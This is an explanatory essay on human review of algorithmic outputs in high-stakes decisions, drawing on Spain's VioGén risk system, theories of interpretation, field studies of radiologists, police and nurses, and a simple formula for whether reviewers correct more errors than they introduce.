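# Human Review of AI Outputs in High-Stakes Decisions

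## Who reviews a machine output, and what can go wrong

Human review of AI outputs means that a person examines what a computer system has produced about somebody before it affects them. The output may be a score, a label, a recommendation, a text or a proposed action. Judges receive risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, child-protection workers receive predictions about which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits. Legislators often require human review, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives several examples. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canadian federal agencies that use high-risk systems must leave the final decision to a human, and Washington State permits some uses of facial recognition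 only if people meaningfully review the high-impact decisions. An arrangement in which no decision takes effect until a person acts is usually called a human in the loop.

An intermediary is anyone between an output and the person it affects who explains, adapts, checks or challenges the output. A reviewer is an intermediary who must accept or change the output before it takes effect.

### From the interview to the appeal

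BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes the case of Lina, who went to the police in Benalmádena, Spain, in January 2025 because her former partner had been threatening her at home. Officers interviewed her and registered the case in VioGén, the system that police in most of Spain use to estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. VioGén held 107,000 active cases in September 2026, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026).

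Since 30 June 2025, police have worked under a newer protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), issued by the Interior Ministry's security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad. An officer enters data, the system returns a risk level, and protection follows, in the same order that *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) describes for an earlier version.

The officers who carry out the first enquiries fill in the form, never the woman herself, and mark each risk indicator yes, no or not known. They should compare her account with other sources (witnesses, relatives, documents, the officers who went to the scene) and use "not known" sparingly. The police must complete a first assessment before she leaves the station, and then have at most 72 hours to complete a final one. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* objects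 that this process assumes women understand the 35 indicators and respond to them clearly. The ministry partly concedes this in its own guidance, which warns officers that victims may be confused, play down the harm or make excuses for the man. A "no" can therefore mean that he never threatened her or that she could not bring herself to mention it, and the system computes the same risk level in both cases.

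VioGén automatically assigns one of four risk levels (low, medium, high or extreme) and adds a flag when the answers match certain patterns, such as those of a potentially lethal case or of children at risk. Lina's officers still had a fifth level, "negligible", at the bottom. The system is simple by current standards, since it uses no machine learning and its cut-off points do not change with use. But the officer is in much the same position as the user of a far more elaborate model, because she did not work out the result herself. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) classes VioGén as likely "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act because police use it to assess who may become the victim of a crime.

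Next the officer has to interpret the result, a step that is easy to overlook because the result is a single word. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for police, describes the assessment as a probabilistic estimate for a particular period and context, which helps a professional decide but does not prove the facts reported. The word on the screen includes none of these qualifications. Partly for this reason, the ministry dropped the old bottom level, whose Spanish name meant "risk not appreciated". It stood for the background risk in the general population, yet some of the women who received it were later attacked, a few of them seriously. The scale may also measure something other than what its reader fears. The version that *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* analysed measured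 the risk of any renewed violence, however mild, rather than the risk of a killing. Colleagues with the same training tend to interpret such words in the same way, forming what scholars call an interpretive community.

The officer then accepts the level or overrides it, which means replacing it with a different decision. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect, but they may not lower it. They can therefore correct an underestimate, but an overestimate stands until the next assessment. According to officials in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), officers seldom change the level at all. Approving it without any check that could have revealed an error is ratification, which looks the same on file as agreement after careful thought.

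Each risk level carries compulsory measures. At low risk, the woman gets emergency numbers, advice and contact by telephone or in person. Medium risk adds an interview and occasional patrols near her home, her workplace and her children's schools. At high risk, police also watch the man's movements often and at random, and at extreme risk, officers protect the woman in person around the clock. The next routine assessment is due within 72 hours at the highest level, rising to 90 days at the lowest. A report with every marked indicator also goes to a judge and a prosecutor, who read the same output with a different question in mind. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that VioGén is one of several things she considers when deciding on a restraining order, and that she sometimes grants one to a woman whom the system rates at low risk.

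Lina's risk level was medium. A court in Málaga refused her a restraining order, and the police had 30 days to follow up. Three weeks after her visit, she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner.

Police must tell a woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, which gives her a basis for challenging the level if she thinks it is wrong. Changing it requires a new assessment, which police carry out when they receive new information or when a judge or prosecutor asks for one. Courts can also review a case afterwards. In September 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the deficient protection that the Guardia Civil had given a woman who reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "not appreciated" without further enquiries (del Pozo Pérez, 2023).

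### The people around the reviewer

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person exercising judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as Lina's officer did. Other people are less directly involved in individual cases.

A supervisor watches a whole system as it runs and can stop it or have it changed. VioGén's central administration does part of this work by overseeing how units apply the procedures and receiving the reports on homicides. A supervisor may never see Lina's form, but she might notice that the system keeps rating a certain kind of case too low, a pattern no single officer can see. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) divides oversight of a running system into monitoring, to detect failures, and intervening, which can mean overwriting a decision, changing an input or passing the problem to somebody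 else. The paper adds that the people who do this are usually experts in the subject but can also be specialists trained to detect AI failures.

A heavy workload can turn a reviewer into a supervisor without anyone deciding that it should. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Even if a reviewer signs off on all 82, she has so little time that she must choose which ones to look at, which is a supervisor's job.

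The specialist explains outputs to colleagues. She knows where the cut-off points lie, which answers weigh most and what period the forecast covers. AlgorithmWatch interviewed Oskar Fernandez for *Basque Country* about the separate tool that the Basque police use. He is both a chief inspector there and a developer of the platform, so he can explain one job in terms of the other. Specialists influence decisions they don't sign. For example, a doctor who asks a statistician whether 0.7 is high will probably act on the answer.

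An advocate acts for the person affected. In Spain, a woman can have a lawyer with her even before she files a complaint, and victims who have trouble communicating or following the procedure can get professional help from a procedural facilitator. A challenge to a decision is called contestation, whether the advocate or the woman herself brings it. A reviewer's duty is to seek the right level, whereas the woman's lawyer may press for more protection and the man's lawyer for less.

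### Wrong outputs and wrong reviews

A false negative is a harm that came without an alarm, and a false positive is an alarm that no harm followed. Whether Lina's "medium" rating was a false negative depends on which risk levels count as alarms. The scale has four levels, so the line can be drawn in three places. If only "high" and above count, the system missed Lina. If "medium" also counts, the system did raise an alarm, and the failure was that "medium" brings so little protection. A single death also cannot show that the system underestimated the probability of an attack, since some of the men it correctly places at medium risk will attack. It takes many cases to show that the estimates run too low.

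If police lower the score that triggers an alarm, they leave fewer women in danger unprotected but send more patrols to women whom nobody was going to attack. False negatives are also easier to see than false alarms. A false negative can end in an attack that appears in a police file and a newspaper report. But if officers guard a woman rated at extreme risk day and night and nothing happens, her file doesn't show whether the alarm was false or the guard prevented an attack.

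The large number of cases rated low risk adds to the difficulty. *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (El Español, 2026) reports that police in the province of Málaga had 5,070 active cases at the end of October 2026: 4,504 at low risk, 537 at medium, 28 at high and one at extreme. An officer looking for a danger that the system has missed must look mainly among the 4,504 low-risk cases.

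Automation bias works against the reviewer here. It is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow an automated output or to stop looking when it raises no alarm. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* defines it as over-reliance on a system's outcomes, which is reasonable but doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. In what psychologists call an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong output. For example, an officer hears a woman describe a threat that no indicator on the form covers, sees "medium" on the screen and leaves the rating unchanged. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something the system failed to flag. For example, the system doesn't warn that a case is potentially lethal, so the officer never asks the question whose answer would have worried her.

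Omissions are harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. VioGén has a small feature that may help. It displays a case's earlier flags even when the new assessment does not trigger them.

An officer who accepts a wrong level from the machine is mistaken but not biased if no evidence against it was available to her. A reviewer who distrusts every output is no safer, because she will replace some correct outputs with wrong ones.

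### What there is to check

How a reviewer should check an output depends on the kind of output. The Basque police tool shows the difference between a score and a label. Its developer told AlgorithmWatch that the form has 20 questions worth up to 48 points in total, and that more than 10 points counts as medium risk, more than 18 as high and more than 24 as severe. A reviewer who sees a score of 17 can check which answers produced the points and whether those answers are true. The reviewer also has to know what the score predicts.

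A reviewer who sees only the label "medium" cannot tell how close the case was to the next label, which is the useful thing to know. A woman with 11 points and a woman with 18 both get the label "medium", although one more answer would make the second woman's risk "high".

Reviewing generated text is a different kind of work. If a system drafts the summary of a police interview, the reviewer has to check each sentence against the recording or her notes, because one sentence can be false even when the rest are true. She also has to check for omissions, since a fluent paragraph can read as complete when something is missing. She edits the draft rather than accepting or overriding it as a whole, and any errors she misses go out under her name.

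A proposed action can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. It may be unlawful, beyond the unit's means, or unsuited to the woman's life. For example, VioGén's personal safety plan lists precautions for the woman, and the officer unticks those that do not suit her, so any that the officer fails to consider stay in. The risk level is also partly a proposed action, because compulsory measures come with it. An officer who checks only whether "medium" is a fair description has not examined whether those measures are appropriate.

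### Two hopes

People who require review mostly hope that the reviewer will catch errors and that somebody will answer for the decision. Green describes policymakers as expecting reviewers to catch errors as a form of quality control. Faas and colleagues similarly distinguish a practical reason for oversight, that humans can detect bad outputs and step in when a system fails, from an ethical one, that it secures accountability and keeps human judgment in decisions about people's lives.

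Official statements often express these hopes together. Fernando Miró, who directs the university centre now working on an update of VioGén, told El Español in *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry's one red line has always been that an algorithm cannot decide by itself. That rule does not establish whether human involvement improves the decisions. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, argues that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people are able to provide it. He also fears that such policies undermine the second hope, because they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the front-line worker who used it.

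An investigator can test whether reviewers improve on a machine's outputs by giving them cases with known answers and counting how many wrong outputs they correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones. That count cannot settle whether review makes anyone accountable. Naming an officer on the file satisfies the rule that someone must answer for the decision, but the officer may have lacked both the information and the time to decide otherwise.

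## How professionals give an output its meaning

An officer has to know what "medium" on her screen means before she can agree or disagree with it. Training and daily work have taught her where it falls on VioGén's scale and what protection comes with it. A relative of the woman being assessed might hear the same word and conclude that the woman is fairly safe. Both hear the word correctly but bring different knowledge to it. The American literary theorist Stanley Fish based a general account of reading on such differences.

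### The list that became a poem

Fish's essay *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976) concerns an edition that collects criticism of Milton's poems. In one sonnet, Milton praises the man who can judge certain pleasures and "spare to interpose them oft". Some critics take "spare" to mean "find time", which makes the line a recommendation, while others take it to mean "refrain", which makes it a warning. Both sides cite Milton's wording. Fish argued that studying the wording more closely would not settle the disagreement, because readers use assumptions they already hold to pick out the features of a text, so each side finds the evidence it needs. For Fish, such shared assumptions hold an interpretive community together.

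Fish's best-known illustration comes from *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980). In 1971 he was teaching two courses in the same room, one on linguistics and criticism and the other on seventeenth-century English religious poetry. When the first class left, its reading assignment was still on the blackboard. It was a column of linguists' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, the last with a question mark because Fish was unsure of the spelling. He drew a frame around the names, added a page number and told the poetry students that this was a religious poem like the ones they had been studying.

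They interpreted it without difficulty, except for the name Hayes. Jacobs suggested Jacob's ladder, and Rosenbaum, German for "rose tree", suggested the Virgin Mary. Thorne suggested the crown of thorns, Levin recalled the tribe of Levi, and Ohman could be "omen" or "amen".

Fish concluded that the students found poetic features because they already knew how to look at a poem. People usually suppose the reverse, that a reader notices the features of a poem and therefore reads it as one. He didn't think the first class had a more natural view of the board, since only somebody who has been to school sees an assignment in a column of names. He also didn't think readers can make a text mean whatever they like. The students used methods their course had taught them, which is why they could follow and improve on each other's suggestions.

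Fish's classroom example is weak evidence, because it involved one class with no comparison group, and he had told the students that the names were a poem. It does show that trained readers can find rich, orderly meaning in something whose maker put none of it there. But Fish had written the list as an assignment, so there was still a fact about what it was, and the students were mistaken about it.

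Fish wrote about literature, but several scholars have since applied related ideas to machines, mostly to machine-written text. In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) reports Maciag's argument that a text affects interpretive communities in the same way whether a person or a program produced it. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that communities use different frameworks to make sense of the world, so one tradition may dismiss as unsupported what another accepts as fact. They want people who evaluate generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to study the users and the setting as well as the output.

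Neither work deals with officials who have to approve a risk score. Treating a police unit or a hospital department as an interpretive community therefore extends Fish's idea, and nobody has tested this extension. It is plausible because people in the same unit or department learn from the same manuals and senior colleagues what a given word or mark usually means. Screen design is also a rough counterpart to the frame Fish drew, since people are likely to read a number under the heading "risk" differently from the same number in a spreadsheet.

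### What makes 550 mean high risk

Philosophers of language have a rival answer, in which meaning depends much less on the reader. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, develop it through an invented mortgage applicant, Lucie, who gives her bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. A program called SmartCredit gives her a very poor credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what the number means and what gives it that meaning.

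Inspecting the program doesn't help her. SmartCredit is a neural network, made up of many small calculations that feed into one another. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections. The bank can show her every calculation in her case, but none of them looks like a judgment about money. When she asks what one unit's output of 13,483 shows about her, the bank replies that the number means nothing on its own.

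The program's history is more informative. Its programmers started with a general-purpose network and a database of millions of old cases, each pairing a person's details with the score a human credit assessor had given. Over and over, the network produced a score for a case, the programmers' scoring method compared it with the assessor's, and the network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. The same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films from different training material.

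To explain why this history matters, Cappelen and Dever borrow from Saul Kripke's theory of names. A man who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist can still talk about him, because his use of the name goes back, from speaker to speaker, to the people who named Feynman as a baby. A speaker can even be badly wrong about the thing she is naming and still refer to it. Philosophers call such theories externalist because they hold that something outside the speaker's head settles the meaning.

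Kripke's theory does not directly fit SmartCredit, which never pointed at anything or meant to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever propose that training gives its output a meaning instead. People label past borrowers as high or low risk, a scoring rule rewards the program for matching the labels, and after enough rounds its output refers to the property of being high risk.

They test the idea in a dialogue with Alfred, a sceptical engineer who thinks that only people mean things. When a skin-cancer program prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", Alfred suggests, the programmer is really the one speaking. They then imagine that a perverse programmer had changed the display so that the same calculation printed a verdict of murder. Alfred agrees that this would not have turned the program into legal software, because its training made it a detector of a medical condition. The words on a screen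 can therefore differ from the property that a system tracks. A reviewer who reads "high risk" is relying on somebody's decision to attach that label to the number.

Even a program's training history doesn't fully settle what its output means. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels thousands of past borrowers by whether they defaulted and mislabels three. One could say that the program learned to detect high risk from slightly faulty examples or, more pedantically, that it learned to detect people who are either high risk or one of those three. Which description is right depends on whether the output gets its meaning from what Pat intended or from what the labelled cases had in common. If Pat also invents some borrowers to enlarge the set, there is no fact about whether they would have repaid, only Pat's opinion.

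The scoring rule used in training matters too. Suppose a borrower really is high risk and the program gives this a probability of *p*. The Brier penalty, in the form Cappelen and Dever use for this example, is 2(1 − *p*)², and the log-loss penalty is −log₁₀ *p*. If *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent, from 1.96 to just under 2, while the log-loss penalty rises from 2 to 3. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes much more strongly.

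Suppose that SmartCredit often assigns high confidence to wrong predictions about people who speculate in bitcoin. Depending on the scoring rule, the best description of what it detects might be "high risk" or "high risk, or else a bitcoin speculator". Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives users the most knowledge, which depends on how many speculators apply and what the bank intends to do with the answer. The same program's output could therefore mean slightly different things at two banks. This gives users a larger role than the word "externalist" suggests, and it brings the theory closer to Fish's than it first appears.

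Knowing what a score of 550 means does not settle whether Lucie should get her mortgage. In the story, one part of the system produces the score and another turns it into a refusal. Two banks could agree on what 550 means and still treat her differently, because one accepts more risk or charges more for it. Lucie also cannot tell from the score which facts counted against her, and the bank cannot tell her either. She wonders about her income, some late card payments in her early twenties and the French film fans she follows online.

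Cappelen and Dever also consider an analysis on which SmartCredit's real output is that *somebody with these characteristics* is high risk, and the bank adds the assumption that Lucie is that somebody. They see difficulties in this analysis and explore another, but it points to something a reviewer can check without understanding the network, namely whether the late payments were Lucie's.

Some outputs need further context before anyone can use them. The book describes a hypothetical public-safety program, Lockdown, that prints "safe" for a user in Oslo and "unsafe" for one in Stockholm. Each result refers to the user's own location. Somebody who forwards the Oslo result to a colleague in Stockholm gives the false impression that Stockholm is safe, even though the output was correct.

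### Whether a whole profession can misread an output

The obvious objection to Fish is that a prediction either comes true or doesn't. A man whom VioGén rates as low risk either attacks his former partner again or doesn't, and police officers' conventions don't change which happens.

A defender of Fish can rightly reply that people first had to agree on what counts as an attack, which matters in practice to an officer who might mistake a forecast of any violence for a forecast of killings. But once people have fixed the event and the period, what happens determines whether the forecasts were accurate. If a bank's program gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 20 per cent chance of default and 400 of them default, its estimates were too low, even if every loan officer found them sensible. Kommers and colleagues, who stress how many valid interpretations a poem or an image can have, accept that ordinary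 scoring works for well-defined tasks with a single correct answer.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a related criticism in *Sophistry about Conventions* (1985). She accused Fish of extreme relativism and pointed out that he relies on the principle of non-contradiction to judge between rival positions, although his theory leaves little room for standards that hold across communities.

On Cappelen and Dever's account, if a bank's staff all came to believe that 550 was an excellent score, they would be wrong, because the training history outweighs the users' beliefs. But Cappelen and Dever still give the community a role. They imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training until its results no longer match the original labels. It may have become better at finding cancer than the doctors who trained it, it may be detecting a medically sounder category than "cancer",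 or its results may have become nonsense. They find it plausible that many questions about what such outputs mean have no answer until speakers make further decisions.

It seems best to keep a modest version of Fish's view. Professional communities decide what an output is evidence of, how seriously to take it and what should follow, but not whether the forecast was right.

A community can therefore share a blind spot. In the first version of Lucie's case, SmartCredit learned from scores that human assessors had given. If those assessors habitually marked down people from a certain district, the program would learn to do the same, and a reviewer who had trained under them would find its scores reasonable. Her agreement would be no evidence that the scores were right, because she and the program had learned from the same assessors.

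In the later version, Pat's labels record who actually defaulted. This is better because borrowers from the district who repaid would count as evidence against the prejudice. But a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If the old assessors rejected nearly everyone from the district, the bank has little of the evidence that could have corrected them.

Fish's own book suggests that outsiders can expose such a blind spot. The critic Terry Eagleton complained that Fish's theory makes Fish immune to criticism, because an objection he can understand already belongs to his own community and one he cannot understand doesn't count. If professions worked that way, reviewers could never learn from anyone outside their own. But the book's title comes from a student who asked a colleague of Fish's whether there was a text in his class. The colleague named the textbook. She explained that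 she wanted to know whether he believed in texts with settled meanings, and after a moment he understood her, because he recognised the kind of question that Fish's students asked. People who know something of another community can correct a misreading. The judge in Málaga who sometimes grants a restraining order to a woman at "low" risk is perhaps doing this too, although nobody has shown that her decisions protect women better than the score does.

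### Outputs as candidate readings

Razeghi, a computer scientist at Harvard, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to advise people who use large language models. He proposes that they treat whatever the model writes as a candidate reading, a proposed interpretation of some material that has no authority until an accountable person has examined and adopted it. He reserves the word "understanding" for people, who live in a history and a tradition and can answer for what they conclude.

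The mistake Razeghi most wants to prevent is what he calls interpretive misplacement. A user treats a fluent output as the settled meaning of a text when nobody has stated the frame behind it, kept the other defensible readings, or shown which passages support it. For example, a clerk might ask a model what a court decided in an earlier case and get an answer in which every sentence is accurate. But if the answer follows the literal wording of a statute, and other judges would have followed the statute's purpose, the clerk has received one side of an unresolved dispute and may not realise there is another. Checking the facts would not reveal the problem. Razeghi calls the general tendency hermeneutic flattening, and he worries that dissenting opinions are among the first things lost.

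Razeghi describes the work as a loop. A person asks a question from within her "horizon", the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's term for the background that makes some questions occur to her and others not. The model turns her question, and any documents that come with it, into text. She interprets that text, and it influences what she asks next. A narrow first question can therefore produce a narrow answer and then a still narrower question. Razeghi uses the term "interpretive collapse" for cases where a person and a system settle too early on one way of framing a problem. This is the earlier worry about a community's blind spots, except that the community now includes the machine.

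His remedy is a procedure for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse. The people involved, with the system's help, set out several readings of the case and write down what each one assumes about facts and values. The readings must differ in their conclusions, in the evidence they use or in the conditions under which they hold, not just in their wording. The people then compare the evidence for each reading, choose one, and record the remaining disagreement and the name of the person who authorised the choice.

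Razeghi also wants the screen to show what he calls an artificial horizon. For a legal assistant, this would list the jurisdiction, the period of case law, the approach to interpretation and the sources the system treats as authoritative. A lawyer could then change one of these settings and see whether the answer changes.

Razeghi's argument is conceptual, and he offers no experiment showing that people who follow the procedure decide better. Writing out rival readings also takes time that a busy office may not have, and several readings from one model may all omit the same thing. Razeghi is aware of the second problem, since he warns users not to count on a model to point out its own biases.

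He writes about text and does not apply his questions to scores, but a reviewer could ask some of them about a score: risk of what, over what period, and compared with whom? A bare "medium" gives her no passages to look up, however, so she has to find the supporting evidence somewhere else.

### Three radiology departments

Fieldwork can show where reviewers find that evidence and whether they look for it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Beginning in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours there, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Many of the radiologists reasoned aloud because they were teaching students as they worked, which let the researchers record doubts that would never appear in a written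 report.

Three departments each used an AI tool, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for children's bone age. All three relied on neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their findings. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In every department, the opinion and the result differed in most cases.

The lung specialists examined CT scans, which show the chest as a long series of thin slices. They were looking for nodules, small growths that appear as white spots among hundreds of harmless ones. The tool circled each spot it classified as a nodule, often including spots the radiologist had passed over.

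She then went back to the scan, enlarged the area and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. She changed the contrast to judge the tissue's density and opened earlier scans to see whether the spot had grown. Another radiologist was puzzled by three unexpected circles. He investigated all of them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. A third recognised two circled spots as bits of bone, which can look like nodules.

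Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation" for the way radiologists looked for their own reasons to accept or reject a spot the tool had circled. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists never learned why the tool had circled it. They found their reasons in the scan, and also drew on anatomy and the patient's history. This took extra time on cases they thought they had finished, but they spent it willingly. When the tool was out of order one afternoon, a radiologist put a case aside, followed up with the technician, and only reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

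The breast specialists behaved differently. Each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. Their tool marked suspicious places on a mammogram, but many of the marks fell on scars or stable calcium deposits that the radiologist had already judged harmless. The radiologists glanced at these marks and moved on, which one of them called "blowing it off." A radiologist who was worried about a spot also would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

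Some of these dismissals had good grounds. One radiologist ignored a mark because the same mass had appeared in images from a couple of years earlier. Another conceded that the tool detected tiny calcifications better than she did, but it also marked many that did not matter. A reader who has learned from long experience that most marks are useless isn't careless to give the next one little attention, but she will do the same with the one that matters.

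Estimating bone age is a simpler task. A radiologist compares an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, and picks the closest match. The AI tool entered its estimate, in years and months, in the report before the radiologist opened the case. This precision baffled the radiologists. One asked how anybody could justify a figure such as 11 years and 8 months, since she could not have done so herself.

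In one case she judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, while the tool estimated that he was close to 10. She checked the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and kept her opinion. Unlike the lung specialists, she had no neighbouring slices to search. The hospital had not installed an existing technique that could have shown which parts of the hand influenced the tool's result.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain their findings with research on how experts from different fields work together, but Fish's idea also fits the bone-age department rather well. The radiologists there read hand X-rays in steps of a year, and their training had not taught them to interpret an answer in months. Unlike the presence of cancer in a lung nodule, bone age is also partly a convention, because it is the age of the standard textbook image that a hand most resembles.

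Only one department interrogated its tool. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the tool relieves a doubt the professional already has, how much time she has, and how much other evidence she can consult. Attitudes to AI don't seem to explain this, because all three departments welcomed new technology, and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. But the departments differed in workload, images, disease and tool, so a study of one hospital cannot show which difference was decisive. Lebovitz and colleagues leave that question to later research.

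The researchers didn't measure accuracy. The lung specialists felt more certain after interrogating the tool, but they could have become more certain without making better diagnoses. The hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients, so nobody could tell whether the breast specialists were right to ignore their tool. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of a spot the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the spot benign. The tool might have spared the woman a second visit, but it would take years of follow-up to know. Lebovitz and colleagues add that professionals who regularly adopt a tool's findings may also adopt its errors.

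The study concludes that human review is close to automation when the reviewer does not relate the tool's claims to her own. This is right about a reviewer who accepts outputs blindly. It is less convincing for the breast and bone-age specialists, who mostly ignored their tools and decided much as they would have without them. The hospital had paid for a second opinion, but the tools made these specialists slower and had little effect on their decisions.

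### Officers, nurses and judges

A radiologist interprets the output for her own use. In other organisations, one person interprets it for a colleague, and so has considerable influence over what the colleague believes the output means.

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of intelligence officers in the Dutch police. The officers had to explain to police managers the predictions of a learning algorithm that forecast where and when crimes would occur. At first they acted as messengers and passed the predictions on. Managers needed to know what to do about them, so the officers became interpreters, who used other police information to suggest why a place might be at risk. But they could not see how the algorithm reached its predictions any better than the managers could, so their explanations were guesses.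 In the end they acted as curators and replaced predictions with their own judgments.

The officers added police knowledge, without which a forecast for an area on the map gives a manager little to act on. But managers could then no longer easily tell the algorithm's prediction from an officer's opinion. The study describes how the officers' role changed. Their choices may have anticipated crime better than the predictions they replaced, but the study did not test this.

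At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, nurses on a rapid-response team had a similar task but less power. A system called Sepsis Watch estimated which emergency patients were developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The nurses monitored the results and phoned the emergency doctors. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the nurses made these calls useful. They looked into the patient's record before calling, so that they could offer more than a score. They learned to judge when a busy doctor could listen and how to raise a possible diagnosis with someone who outranked them and, unlike them, had usually seen the patient.

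Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the new system had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses repaired them with each call. This work took time and tact, and the hospital's account of the technology tended to omit it. The study examined how the system became part of clinical work and did not measure whether the nurses' additions led to more correct diagnoses.

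Court professionals have sometimes given an output almost no meaning. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new instrument that assessed the risk that a convicted person would reoffend. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss points to local habits concerning pre-sentence reports, changes the state's sentencing commission had made to the instrument after years of opposition, and poor delivery of the results to judges, rather than to a general distrust of machines. The judges added no context to the output because it hardly entered their reasoning. The state had worked for years on an instrument that had little visible effect, and interviews could not show whether ignoring it made sentences better or worse.

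Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found more active resistance when they compared their fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff in both places feared that predictive tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some put off using the tools, and some obscured the data that the tools and managers relied on. Their reasons may often have been good, since they knew things about a case that a score left out. But an official who quietly works around a score leaves no record of what she knew or why it mattered. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. They did not measure whether the workarounds made decisions more accurate.

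## How to measure whether review corrects errors

The officers, nurses and judges in these field studies added to, replaced or ignored the machine outputs they received, and the researchers could not tell whether this improved their decisions. To find out, an investigator has to know which outputs were wrong and what reviewers did with them. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers are then enough to tell whether review helped.

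The system's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers replace with a wrong decision. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

The errors that remain after review have two origins. Reviewers let some wrong outputs through, which contributes *e*(1 − *h*), and they spoil some right ones, which contributes (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is the sum:

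*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps if this sum is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to:

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

Reviewers therefore have to repair more outputs than they spoil. Put differently, more than half of their overrides must be right.

### Two offices with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers in one office correct 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and wrongly change 2 per cent of the right ones. They correct 300 of the 500 errors, miss 200 and create 190 new ones. That leaves 390 errors, so the error rate falls from 5 to 3.9 per cent. The reviewers override 490 outputs and accept the other 95.1 per cent, which is about the acceptance rate that officials have given for VioGén.

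Reviewers in a second office override 490 outputs at random, perhaps because their manager wants to see some overrides. Only about 25 of those outputs were wrong. The other 465 or so were correct until the reviewers changed them, so the error rate rises to 9.4 per cent.

Both offices accept 95.1 per cent of outputs, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by acceptance rate alone. Nor can that rate alone show that reviewers are approving outputs without checking them. Reviewers could check every output in a batch and accept them all because none contained errors.

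The acceptance rate is more useful alongside the error rate, because reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they override. If 20 per cent of all outputs were wrong and reviewers overrode only 4.9 per cent of all outputs, they could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

If the system improves, the same reviewers can start to add more errors than they correct. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when *e* = *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is about 3.2 per cent for the first office. If only 1 per cent of the system's outputs are wrong, and *h* and *f* stay the same, review raises the error rate to about 2.4 per cent, because reviewers have few errors left to correct but about as many right outputs to spoil as before.

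### When one error costs more than another

Failing to protect a woman from a dangerous man usually does more harm than protecting her from a harmless one. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) allow for this by adding the share of false negatives to ℓ times the share of false positives, where ℓ is the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative.

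The same weights extend the condition for useful review. Let *r*ₙ and *r*ₚ be the shares of all cases in which reviewers repair a false negative and a false positive, and *s*ₙ and *s*ₚ the shares in which they create one. Review lowers the total cost if:

*r*ₙ + ℓ*r*ₚ > *s*ₙ + ℓ*s*ₚ

If ℓ is 1, this is the earlier condition again.

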